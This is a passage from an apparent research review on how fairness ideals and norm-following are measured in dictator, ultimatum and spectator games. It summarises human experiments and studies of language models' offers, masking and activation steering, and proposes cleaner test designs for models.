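Averaging the share given over both positions, a natural thing to do in a dictator game, also loses all the information about ideals. In the game with a pot of 1,000, a libertarian offers 200 in A's position and 800 in B's, a liberal egalitarian offers 333 and 667, and an egalitarian offers 500 both times. All three offer 500 on average, and with any pot they would average half of it.

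### Separating the ideal from the weight on it

People who know what is fair don't always do it. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) therefore models a choice as a compromise between money and fairness. If a person keeps *y* and believes that *m* would be her fair share, her utility is

*V* = *γy* − *β*(*y* − *m*)²/(2*X*)

where *γ* is the weight she puts on money and *β* the weight she puts on fairness. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the fair share, so small departures cost her little. Setting the derivative to zero gives the amount she keeps:

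*y* = *m* + *γX*/*β*

She takes her fair share plus a selfish margin, up to the whole pot. If *β* is zero she keeps everything.

Suppose three people in A's position each keep 800 of the 1,000. The first is a libertarian who thinks 800 is fair and adds no selfish margin. The second is a liberal egalitarian who thinks 667 is fair and adds 133, and the third is an egalitarian who thinks 500 is fair and adds 300. In B's position, however, the libertarian would keep 200, the liberal egalitarian 467 and the egalitarian 800.

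Two answers are therefore enough, in principle, to find both unknowns. If an agent keeps *y*ᴬ in A's position and *y*ᴮ in B's, the formula implies that it considers A's fair share to be (*X* + *y*ᴬ − *y*ᴮ)/2 and has a selfish margin of (*y*ᴬ + *y*ᴮ − *X*)/2. For the liberal egalitarian these are 667 and 133. The calculation fails if the agent keeps the whole pot in either position, because its true margin could then be larger than the calculated one. It also assumes that the agent holds the same ideal in both positions and doesn't pick whichever one favours it.

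Cappelen and colleagues ran the experiment with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, then about $50, and a randomly assigned rate of return of 2 or 4. They could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games and keep whatever they didn't invest. In each game they saw their partner's rate of return, investment and income, and proposed how to divide the pair's combined income. A random draw decided which proposal would count.

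The average offer was 27% of the pot. The students gave nothing in 31% of cases and exactly half in 27%. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals required, so the researchers could not sort individuals into types. Instead, they estimated the mix of ideals and weights on fairness that best explained all 190 proposals. The estimated shares were 43.5% egalitarian, 38.1% liberal egalitarian and 18.4% libertarian. About 35% of students put so little weight on fairness that their most common choice was to give nothing, and another 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal.

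The standard errors are about nine points for each of the two biggest groups, so egalitarians and liberal egalitarians may well be equally common. It is clearer that no single ideal is enough, because dropping any one of them made the model fit much worse. Dropping the liberal egalitarian ideal also raised the estimated egalitarian share from 43.5% to 67.4%. A builder who tests only for equality and "each keeps what they produced" would therefore wrongly find a large egalitarian majority.

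### Luck against merit

Spectators have none of their own money at stake, so the design doesn't need to estimate how selfish they are and can be much simpler. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, recruited workers online and paired them after they had finished the same task. One worker in each pair initially received $6 and the other nothing. They then asked 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, largely representative of their countries, whether to move any of the money. Each spectator decided for one real pair, and the workers received what the spectator chose.

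Each spectator saw one of three versions. In the luck version, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the merit version, the more productive worker had got it. In the efficiency version, a lottery had decided, but every dollar given to the loser cost the winner two. The researchers measured inequality as the gap between the two incomes divided by their sum. For two people, this equals the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, scaled to run from 0 when incomes are equal to 1 when one person has everything.

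| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally after a difference in productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Rise in inequality from luck to merit | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| Rise in inequality from adding a cost | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| Average inequality over all versions | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The cause of the inequality mattered a great deal, but the cost of removing it hardly mattered. This fits poorly with the view that people mainly want the largest total payoff, although Engelmann and Strobel found much stronger concern for the total with a different design.

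Each spectator saw only one version, so Almås and colleagues had to infer the ideals by comparing groups. They counted spectators who split equally in the merit version as egalitarian, and those who left everything with the lottery winner as libertarian. To estimate the meritocratic share, they took the percentage who gave more to the productive worker and subtracted the percentage who gave more to the lottery winner. The subtraction removes people who would have favoured the richer worker even if luck had decided who was richer.

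A "libertarian" here leaves people with what they were initially paid, even if it was a lottery prize, whereas a libertarian in the Norwegian student experiment gives people what they produced. The definition here also counts anyone who is merely reluctant to interfere, so the wording of the options can change the estimate. *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game* reports an experiment that kept the available divisions the same but made the option of not redistributing more salient, and the share of spectators who chose it rose from 12.3% to 38.0%.

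### How much people differ

Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, gave a similar task to 271 MBA students at Cornell University, mostly in compulsory classes so that the study wouldn't attract only people interested in the subject. Each student decided for three pairs of workers, one in each version. The researchers compared the students with four samples meant to represent the US population: the one from Almås and colleagues, one from Cohn and colleagues, one from Harrs and Sterba, and their own from a Federal Reserve survey. The table also includes Norway.

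| Spectators | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Almås and colleagues | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| US, Almås and colleagues | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| US, Cohn and colleagues | 17.5% | 60.3% | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| US, Harrs and Sterba | 14.6% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| US, Federal Reserve survey | 8.6% | 36.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |
| MBA students | 9.9% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

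The libertarian share ranges from 9% to 40% across the four US samples, so "the American distribution" is a poor target for a model. Some of the variation may come from the steps in which spectators could move money, which were $1 in the study by Almås and colleagues, 50 cents in the MBA study and 10 cents in the one by Harrs and Sterba. Smaller steps give people more options other than the exact choices that define an egalitarian or a libertarian.

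When inequality came from a coin toss, the MBA students left more of it in place than the public did, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.43 against 0.29 in the four US samples combined. When it came from a difference in performance, the gap was small, at 0.61 against 0.57. The MBA students also reacted strongly to the cost of redistribution, which raised their Gini coefficient by 0.21. Fehr and colleagues had suspected something similar about economics students. Preuss and colleagues can't tell whether people who already redistribute this way choose business school or whether they learn it there.

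The students in the large group that fits none of the ideals don't seem to have been careless, as they spent as long on their decisions as the others and passed the attention check equally often. Many were what the researchers call moderates, who made up about a fifth of all the students. Moderates gave the loser of a coin toss more than the loser of a contest but still let the lucky winner keep the larger share. Most moved $1 or $2 of the $6 after a coin toss and nothing after a contest, and the rest moved $2 after a coin toss and $1 after a contest. A test that only checks for exact matches with an ideal can't classify moderates, so it should also record the difference in the amount moved between the two conditions.

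That difference isn't enough on its own either. It is zero for both egalitarians and libertarians, because neither responds to the cause of the inequality. Telling them apart also requires the share given, which is half for egalitarians and nothing for libertarians.

### When luck and merit are hard to tell apart

Real advantages rarely come from a coin toss. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, compared coin tosses that decided the winner with unequal opportunities, in which a random multiplier raised one worker's output before the researchers picked the winner. The 1,170 spectators saw the chance that a coin toss had decided the winner or the size of the multipliers, but not how much work each person had done. They moved 27.6% of earnings to the loser when the luck was a coin toss and 23.3% when it was a multiplier.

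The explanation involves a simple formula. Let *f* be the share that a spectator thinks the worse performer deserves, and *π* the probability that the winner really was the better performer. The best share to give the loser is

*r* = *πf* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0.2, the loser gets 20% if the winner certainly performed better and 50% if the outcome was pure chance. If the probability that the winner performed better, *π*, is 0.75, the loser should get 35%, but a spectator who mistakenly believes it is 0.9 gives only 26%. People make this mistake with multipliers because they expect the effect to grow in proportion to the advantage, when even a small advantage often decides a close contest. When the researchers told spectators the probability directly, the gap between the two kinds of luck became significantly smaller. A low number in such a test can therefore come from poor inference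 rather than tolerance for inequality, in language models as well as in people.

Luck can also affect how hard people work. Preuss and colleagues describe an experiment by Andre in which workers performed very differently because the researcher randomly offered them different piece rates. Spectators rewarded the effort they saw without adjusting for the difference in incentives. A liberal egalitarian who wants shares to follow choices has to decide whether a choice made under a better offer counts in full. A test can avoid this question by drawing the pay rate after the work is done instead of telling workers the rate in advance.

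### A test for language models

Searches found no experiment in which language models, as spectators, judge inequality due to luck and inequality due to effort, though one may exist. The closest studies each lack part of this design. Hosseini and Khanna's models were spectators, but over goods that nobody had produced. Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, asked four open-source models to choose between income distributions without knowing their own place in society. Phi-4 tended towards equality, and Gemma 3 towards a larger total or more risk. Such choices mix fairness with attitudes to risk, and again include nothing about how the money was earned. The company task of Fish and colleagues does include workers of unequal productivity, but giving the productive ones the better-paid jobs also raises revenue. A model that does so because they deserve it gets the same score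 as one that only maximizes revenue.

A proper test needs conditions in which the amounts are the same and only the explanation changes. Suppose K and M fill in forms, K has received $6 and M nothing, and the model can move any whole number of dollars from K to M. In the first condition, both completed 30 forms and a coin toss decided the payment. In the other three, K completed 50 forms and M completed 10, and the prompt gives a different reason for the gap. In the second condition, K worked five hours and M worked one. In the third, both worked one hour, but K was five times as fast. In the fourth, both worked one hour at the same pace, but K had been randomly assigned a better tool. The table shows how many dollars M should end up with under each ideal, assuming that a meritocrat pays in proportion to performance.

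| Why K has the $6 | Egalitarian | Keep initial pay | Keep what you produced | Liberal egalitarian | Meritocratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, equal output | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Longer hours | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greater speed | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Better tool by lot | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No two columns are the same, so the four answers together identify the ideal. A meritocrat differs from a liberal egalitarian only on speed, and from someone who lets people keep what they produced only on the tool. The human studies pooled hours and speed under "productivity", so they don't show how many of their meritocrats would change their minds if they knew the winner was simply gifted.

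A prompt for the speed condition could read: "K and M each spent one hour filling in forms. K works faster and completed 50. M completed 10. K has received $6 and M $0. You may move any whole number of dollars from K to M. How many do you move?" Stating both hours and output means the model doesn't have to make the inference that people got wrong. Asking "How many should you move?" would elicit a moral opinion rather than a decision, so that wording belongs in a separate version.

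Two more conditions are worth adding. In the first, a coin toss decides the payment and each dollar that M gains costs K two, as in the efficiency version by Almås and colleagues. This tests whether the total affects the model's choice. In the second, the prompt gives no reason for K's payment. If the model's answer matches its answer for speed but not for the coin toss, it is treating unexplained money as earned, which would affect its answers to any prompt that doesn't explain where the money came from. For a direct comparison with people, researchers should also run the original wording, which states only that the more productive worker got the money.

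Einwiller and colleagues varied neutral wordings and system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message), and the evidence on salient options makes the same variation necessary here. A model gives 1,200 answers across six conditions, five wordings, both assignments of the labels K and M, both orders of the options, and ten fresh conversations for each combination. The researcher should end each conversation by asking how many forms each person completed and why K got the money, and then set aside answers from a model that misread the case. Recruiting real workers and paying them according to one randomly chosen answer would make the prompt true and cost little at these stakes.

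Results from one model should be read differently from results from people. If 60% of people split the money equally and 40% leave it alone, there are probably two kinds of people. If one model makes those choices in the same proportions over 1,200 conversations, it is a single agent whose decisions vary, and calling it 60% egalitarian would suggest a settled mixture of views that it may not have. Researchers should report how much the answers vary in each condition and whether that variation depends on the wording.

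To learn how much weight a model puts on its ideal when its own payoff is involved, a researcher can have it play the game with a pot of 1,000, once as A and once as B, and apply the two formulas for the fair share and the selfish margin. Einwiller and colleagues found that models that departed from an even split mostly gave away more than half, so the margin may well be negative. The utility function of Cappelen and colleagues doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that nobody dislikes having money. A negative margin would mean that the model gives away more than its own ideal requires, and a score based on the share given would count that as extra fairness.

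## Telling a fairness preference from a learned convention

A language model that gives away half of its money may care about equal payoffs, may have learned that half is the expected answer, or may have recognised a famous experiment and be repeating what it has read. All three can lead to the same offer in the plain dictator game, and rewording the question doesn't show which one is responsible. Einwiller and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from an even split under any of their wordings, amounts or units, which included litres of water and kilograms of rice. Either a firm preference or a firm habit would produce that result.

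Neutral rewordings are better evidence that a model has no settled preference. An agent that cares about payoffs has no reason to treat "BTC" and "Bitcoin" differently, but Google's Gemini did. Several models, including Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, also became much more generous when Einwiller and colleagues replaced a one-line system prompt with the long one written for DeepSeek's chatbot.

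To separate the three explanations, a researcher has to change the game in ways that affect them differently. One prompt can do this with a multiplier and an unfamiliar story: "You and another gardener share 100 litres of water, and you decide how to divide it. Each litre you keep grows 1 kilo of vegetables for you. Each litre you pass on grows 3 kilos for the other gardener. How many litres do you pass on?" Passing 25 litres gives both gardeners 75 kilos. A model that passes 50 out of habit leaves itself with 50 kilos and the other gardener with 150, and a model that remembers the dictator game has no published answer to copy. The researcher should also ask, in a separate conversation, which division makes the harvests equal, because a model that can't work this out may pass 50 for that reason alone.

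### Letting the dictator take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) compared four versions of the game, the first three of which differed only in the dictator's options. Students at the University of Maryland received $5 each, and the dictators received another $5. In the first version, dictators could give any part of the extra $5 to their partner in steps of 50 cents. In the second they could also take $1 from the partner, and in the third they could take up to $5. In the fourth they could again take up to $5, but the players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, $10 for the dictator and $5 for the partner.

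| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Someone who would rather give a dollar than give nothing should still give when taking money is also an option. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that dictators who dislike being ahead strongly enough to give will give $2.50 in each of the first three versions, because that makes the payoffs equal. It predicts that the others will give nothing in the first version and take as much as they can in the next two. The share of givers should therefore have stayed near 71%, but it halved when dictators could take one dollar.

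List suggests that the available options change what counts as decent behaviour. In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, and the experimenter has just handed over free money and asked whether the participant would like to share it. Once taking is possible, giving nothing looks moderate. List admits that the experiment can't establish this mechanism. Even when they could take, many dictators stopped short of the most selfish option. When the money was earned, two thirds neither gave nor took, which fits the respect for earned shares in the spectator experiments. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that an option to take can reverse people's generosity, and suggests that giving in the laboratory may be an artefact of the experiment.

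The same test for a language model should control for another habit, choosing the middle of the available range. Suppose the agent and the other player each have 100 tokens, and the agent has another 100 to divide between them. In one version the agent can give the other player 0 to 100 tokens, and in the other it can also take up to 100. An agent that prefers equal payoffs gives 50 in both versions, but one that picks the midpoint gives 50 in the first and 0 in the second.

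### Asking what is appropriate

To explain giving by a norm, researchers need to measure the norm without looking at what people give, or the explanation is circular. Krupka and Weber (2013) proposed a way to do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*.

1. Participants who are not playing the game read its rules and a list of everything the dictator could do.
2. They rate each action on a scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate.
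3. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one among the other raters. This gives them a reason to report the shared view, even if they personally disagree with it.
4. The researchers convert the ratings into numbers from −1 to 1 and average them. The average for action *a* is its norm rating, *N*(*a*).
5. Other people play the game, and the researchers estimate how much weight they put on money and on the norm.

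In a simple form, with money counted in dollars, the value of an action is

*u*(*a*) = *π*(*a*) + *γN*(*a*)

where *π*(*a*) is the dictator's payoff and *γ* is the weight on the norm.

Krupka and Weber compared a standard dictator game with a "bully" version, in which the recipient starts with money that the dictator can take. The two versions allow the same final payoffs, but people rated the same outcomes differently, and the ratings helped to predict the differences in behaviour. To illustrate with invented ratings, suppose the dictator can end with $10 and leave the other player nothing, or both can end with $5. Raters give the even split a 1 in both versions, but they give −0.6 to keeping all $10 in the standard game and −1 to taking the other player's $5 in the bully version. A dictator who gives the ratings a weight of *γ* = 3 values keeping everything at 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 and the even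 split at 5 + 3 = 8, so she keeps everything in the standard game. In the bully version, taking the $5 is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to her, so she chooses the even split. Someone who cares only about final payoffs would choose the same division in both versions.

Krupka and Weber also found that the weights people put on money and on norms were fairly constant across experiments, so ratings of a new version of the game can predict what people will do in it. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake, and found them stable across the three groups. This is reassuring because ratings that depended on the rater's role would partly measure self-interest.

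To use the method on a language model, a researcher collects human ratings for each version of the game and records the model's choices in separate conversations. If two versions have the same payoffs and the model's choices follow the ratings, the model is responding to the convention. The researcher can also ask the model for its own ratings to see whether it knows the norm, but this has to happen in a fresh conversation so that the rating doesn't influence the choice.

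Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured how much individuals care about following rules in general. Participants moved a figure across a screen past red traffic lights. They were told that the rule was to wait at the lights, but they lost money for every second they waited. Waiting benefited nobody, so concern for another person's payoff can't explain it. Those who waited longer also tended to give more in the dictator game. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, replaced the lights with a choice between two actions and told participants that the rule was to take the costlier one. Choices were similar in five countries.

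This test would probably work badly on language models. Developers train them to follow instructions, so almost all would obey a rule stated in the prompt, leaving no variation to compare with their giving. A more useful prompt would state a custom without telling the model to follow it, for example that people in this town usually pass on 30 tokens out of 100. An agent that prefers equal payoffs has no reason to move to 30.

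### Fitting a utility function to a habit

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten models with publicly available weights, from developers including Mistral, Microsoft, Google and Meta. In their unusual version of the dictator game, the other player could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot, so rejection cost the dictator nothing.

In different prompts, they asked the model to play as Player A, divide a pot with the user ("between us"), or advise Player A. The table shows average offers for six of the models, calculated from the study's regressions for prompts that didn't ask for an explanation.

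| Model | "You are Player A" | "Between us" | Adviser to Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44% | 16% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cook and colleagues attribute the differences to perspective, but the adviser prompt also includes the statement "Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points". Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout may have just followed that objective. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended half even to a client who wanted as many points as possible, which looks more like a stock answer than a preference.

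Some explanations suggest that the models had confused the game with the ultimatum game, because they considered whether the offer would be accepted even though acceptance did not matter here. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by noting that in game theory "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 offered almost nothing because it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing".

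Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula. They assumed that a model chooses among offers in steps of a tenth of the pot, and that the probability of each offer is proportional to *e* raised to the power *v*/*λ*, where *v* is the formula's value for the offer and *λ* measures noise. They left out Gemma 3 because its offers never varied. For all the others except Llama 4 Maverick, the published estimates imply a *β*, the dislike of being ahead, between 1.5 and 3.7, and an *α*, the dislike of being behind, between 1.1 and 2.3. They compare these with human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 from a review of earlier experiments. (They use the two letters the other way round and don't say whether they also swapped the human figures, but the models' estimates are much higher either way.)

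The offers can't support estimates this precise. Below an even split, each extra unit of the pot that the dictator offers raises *v* by 2*β* − 1, and above it each extra unit lowers *v* by 1 + 2*α*. The predicted choices therefore depend only on the ratios (2*β* − 1)/*λ* and (1 + 2*α*)/*λ*, which aren't enough to determine three parameters. OLMo 2's estimates are *β* = 3.7, *α* = 1.1 and *λ* = 0.37, but under the published equations, *β* = 2.1, *α* = 0.3 and *λ* = 0.19 predict the same offers.

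If the formula is right, a cluster of offers at half shows that *β* is above 0.5, which supports a weak form of the conclusion that these models dislike being ahead more than the average person does. It doesn't establish the size of the difference, and it doesn't support the conclusion about being behind, because an *α* of zero would fit equally well. Cook and colleagues themselves say that the formula is flexible enough to rationalise essentially any behaviour in this game.

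A second multiplier would solve the problem. If each token passed is worth *m*, the slope below equal payoffs is (*β*(1 + *m*) − 1)/*λ*. Let *s*₁ and *s*₃ be the slopes estimated with multipliers of 1 and 3. Then *s*₃ − 2*s*₁ = 1/*λ*, which gives *λ* and then *β* and *α*. The second multiplier would also reveal an agent that habitually gives half. Its offers would stay around 50 tokens with a multiplier of 3, where the formula allows a peak only at 25 or zero.

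### What masking removes

Cook and colleagues "masked" the game with other stories to make it harder to recognise. In one, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount of *p* on a position, and receives the full market value if the buyer refuses. Others involve selling yen to a friend or cutting a tenant's rent. The decider's payoff is always highest at *p* = 0.

Most models moved towards giving nothing, and both Llama 4 models gave nothing in the currency stories. Cook and colleagues suggest, based on the models' written reasoning, that the masks worked partly by steering the models away from the academic literature. However, Phi 4 still proposed a discount of about half on the yen, and Gemma 3, which had given nothing in the plain game, offered a rent reduction of about 12%.

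Gemma 3's answer is hard to explain if masking only removes learned responses and leaves the preference. Each story has its own conventions. Landlords sometimes make modest rent reductions, and traders don't give money to institutional buyers. The masks also change who benefits and how close the two parties are, and a person who cares about equality might still see no reason to enrich a bank. One of the rent prompts even asks the model to predict the landlord's offer rather than choose one. A cleaner mask would keep two people with equal claims, as the gardeners have, and change only the surface of the story.

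Cook and colleagues describe an alternative proposed by Gui and Toubia, which is to tell the model what the experiment varies, because a model that has to guess may do so inconsistently. Disclosure can make the answers steadier, but it won't show whether they come from a preference or from the literature. Researchers should at least ask the model, after it has chosen, whether it recognises the experiment, and report the results separately for the cases where it does.

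Asking a model for its reasons is less helpful, because the reasons can change while the offer barely moves. When Cook and colleagues assigned models fictional identities, the identities explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% for the other models they tested this way. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45% and justified the offer by her professional values.

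### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activity. Cook and colleagues gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in calling it "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable", and recorded the difference in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This difference is called a control vector, and adding a multiple of it to the activations pushes the model towards one description or the other. Vectors built from the currency-trading story also changed offers in the plain dictator game, and large enough multiples made even Gemma 3 share.

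Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for more specific components in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away 46.4% of its money under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when it called it selfish. They compared the model's activity under the generous and selfish prompts using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features that people can often interpret. From millions of features, they kept 2,048 that differed in a consistent direction across nine pairs of prompts.

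They then swapped feature values between conditions. Some of the 2,048 features were mainly active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Under the generous prompt, setting these to their values from the selfish prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with an equally large random set of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6 points. They also combined the differences into one direction and added it under a neutral prompt, which affected other games. In a trust game, in which an investor sends money in the hope of a return, adding the direction raised average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered investment to 2.8%.

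This makes it less likely that the model has memorised a separate answer for each game. It doesn't explain why the unmodified model gives 46.4%, because the direction comes from telling the model to act like a generous or a selfish character. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* that entirely different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

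Two results also fit poorly with "altruism" as a name for the direction. Adding the direction raised the minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game, but a responder who cared more about the proposer would accept less. It also raised the amount passed when each token was worth four to the recipient. Passing 20 of 100 tokens equalizes payoffs in that case, so a preference for equality would reduce any larger gift.

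A general push towards larger numbers would explain both results. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three trick arithmetic questions, and the answers hardly changed. But the model may know the right answers well enough to give them despite such a push. Asking it to choose how many tokens to move between two boxes of its own, where the choice has no consequences, would be a stricter test.

### Whether conformity is a counterfeit

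Discounting a model's even split because the model learned it as a convention may seem unfair, since people learn their conventions too. Experiments by List, by Krupka and Weber, and by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that much human giving is norm-following, so the same standard would disqualify many people from being fair. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues go further and define a fair offer as one that meets the local norm.

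I think the objection holds for norms but not for habits. The people in these experiments adjusted to the situation. They judged taking money differently from keeping it, and most of them left earned money alone. They also gave up real money to comply, which a model playing for imaginary dollars can't do. An agent that always passes 50 tokens, regardless of what a token is worth, who earned it or what the recipient expects, has learned a single answer that is often right, but it isn't following a norm in this sense.

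Which norm the agent follows also matters. An agent that offers half everywhere isn't following local custom where people offer much less on average, as they did in the small Peruvian sample in the pooled ultimatum experiments.

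## Reading a generous offer

A proposer in the ultimatum game who offers too little can lose everything. This gives a selfish proposer a reason to be generous that is unrelated to fairness or custom.

Suppose the pot is 100 and the proposer expects responders to accept offers with the probabilities below, which are invented for illustration.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Proposer's average earnings |
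|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 60 | 57 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 70 | 52.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 90 | 27 |

A proposer who cares only about money offers 40%, almost exactly the human average of 40.4%. Any score based on offers would therefore rate this proposer as fair as a typical person.

Small changes in a selfish proposer's beliefs can greatly change its offer. If the proposer thinks responders accept 40 with a probability of only 0.8 and 30 with a probability of 0.6, it expects to earn 48 and 42 from those offers, so it offers half. If it is sure responders accept anything, it offers 1. Three equally selfish agents with different beliefs can thus offer 50, 40 and 1.

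### Removing the veto

The standard way to rule out fear of rejection is to have the same agent play a dictator game with a pot of the same size. The recipient cannot reject the split, so whatever the dictator gives away must have another cause. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994), Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues found that paid dictators gave less than paid proposers offered, and concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain the offers. More than half of the dictators still gave something. Doubling the money made no difference.

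Forsythe and colleagues also ran each game more than once. The results replicated when players were paid, but those of the unpaid ultimatum game did not. Offers from unpaid players are therefore an unstable benchmark for a language model's offers.

A proposer should never offer less in the ultimatum game than she gives as a dictator if she has fixed preferences over final payoffs, likes her favourite split better than both players getting nothing, and thinks a larger offer is at least as likely to be accepted. A smaller offer would be a split she likes less, and responders would be no more likely to accept it. (Gifts of more than half are an exception, because a few responders refuse them.) An agent that offers less when the other player gains a veto therefore either lacks such preferences or misunderstands the game.

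Subtracting the dictator gift from the ultimatum offer can misstate the size of the strategic part. A proposer with the beliefs in the table and a *β* (the Fehr–Schmidt dislike of being ahead) of 0.45 gives nothing as a dictator, because *β* has to exceed 0.5 for her to prefer a one-for-one transfer. As a proposer she values an offer of 50 at 49.5 and an offer of 40 at 0.95 × (60 − 0.45 × 20), or about 48.5, so she offers half. Subtraction would put all 50 down to fear of rejection, but a selfish proposer with the same beliefs would offer only 40.

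To correct for this, a researcher can ask the model in separate conversations how many of 100 responders would accept each possible offer, work out the best selfish offer from the answers, and compare it with the actual one. The model might recite acceptance rates from the literature and ignore them when it chooses, so a version that fixes the belief is also worth adding. In that version, the prompt says, "The other player has already committed to accepting any offer of 10 tokens or more." A selfish proposer would then offer 10, so fear of rejection can't explain an offer of 50.

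### Ten models in both games

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models on both games with pots of 20 to 200,000 rupees, and collected 300 answers for each game and pot. The table shows simple averages of the published results across the five pots.

| Model | Given as dictator | Offered in ultimatum game |
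|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The list of model identifiers has Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 where the text has Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, so those two labels are uncertain.)

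Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to pure self-interest, with no gifts and tiny offers. One of its published chains of reasoning includes the claim that people often reject offers below 20% and ends with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20. GPT-4 looks strictly egalitarian in one game and rather ungenerous in the other.

Polachek and colleagues attribute the pattern in the last five models to a failure to understand the strategic difference between the games, but the instructions may also be responsible. They come from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in northeast India and were meant to elicit low offers. Both versions point out that the smallest offer leaves the proposer with the most money, but the ultimatum version includes a long explanation of why a responder who wants money should accept any offer. GPT-4 and Kimi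 K1.5 may have followed this longer argument. A clean comparison would use instructions that differ only in the sentences about the veto.

The people in the Indian experiment offered 19% on average, less than half the usual figure, so a human benchmark also depends on the instructions. The models were very sensitive to wording too. The prompt already began by asking them to respond as if they were human, but repeating this near the end raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by about 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by about 21. Testing a single pot size isn't enough either. As a dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave half of a 200-rupee pot but a fifth of a 2,000-rupee pot, and its ultimatum offer from the larger pot was twice its gift.

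### Who the proposer works for and who can refuse

Araujo and Uhlig did not run a dictator game, but in their prompts they varied whether the model advised a person and whether the responder was human. The table shows how each change affected the share offered, in percentage points, after adjusting for pot size.

| Model | Average offer | Effect of advising a person | Effect of a human responder | Smallest share it would accept |
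|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10 | +7 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 23.2% | −1 | −24 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | −13 | +27 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.1% | −72 | −2 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +1 | +7 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 67.9% | −5 | +13 | 36.3% |

The effects of one or two points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four models offered people more than they offered other AIs, as a selfish proposer would if it believed that people are more likely than AIs to refuse a low offer. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the models may have picked this up from human experiments. Gemma 3 offered people less than it offered other AIs, and its offers to people were close to the selfish prediction.

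Llama 3.3 gave away 44.1% on average, but almost none of its offers were near that figure. With $10 to divide with another AI, it gave away about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. Llama 3.2 changed similarly as a responder. It demanded at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted very small offers.

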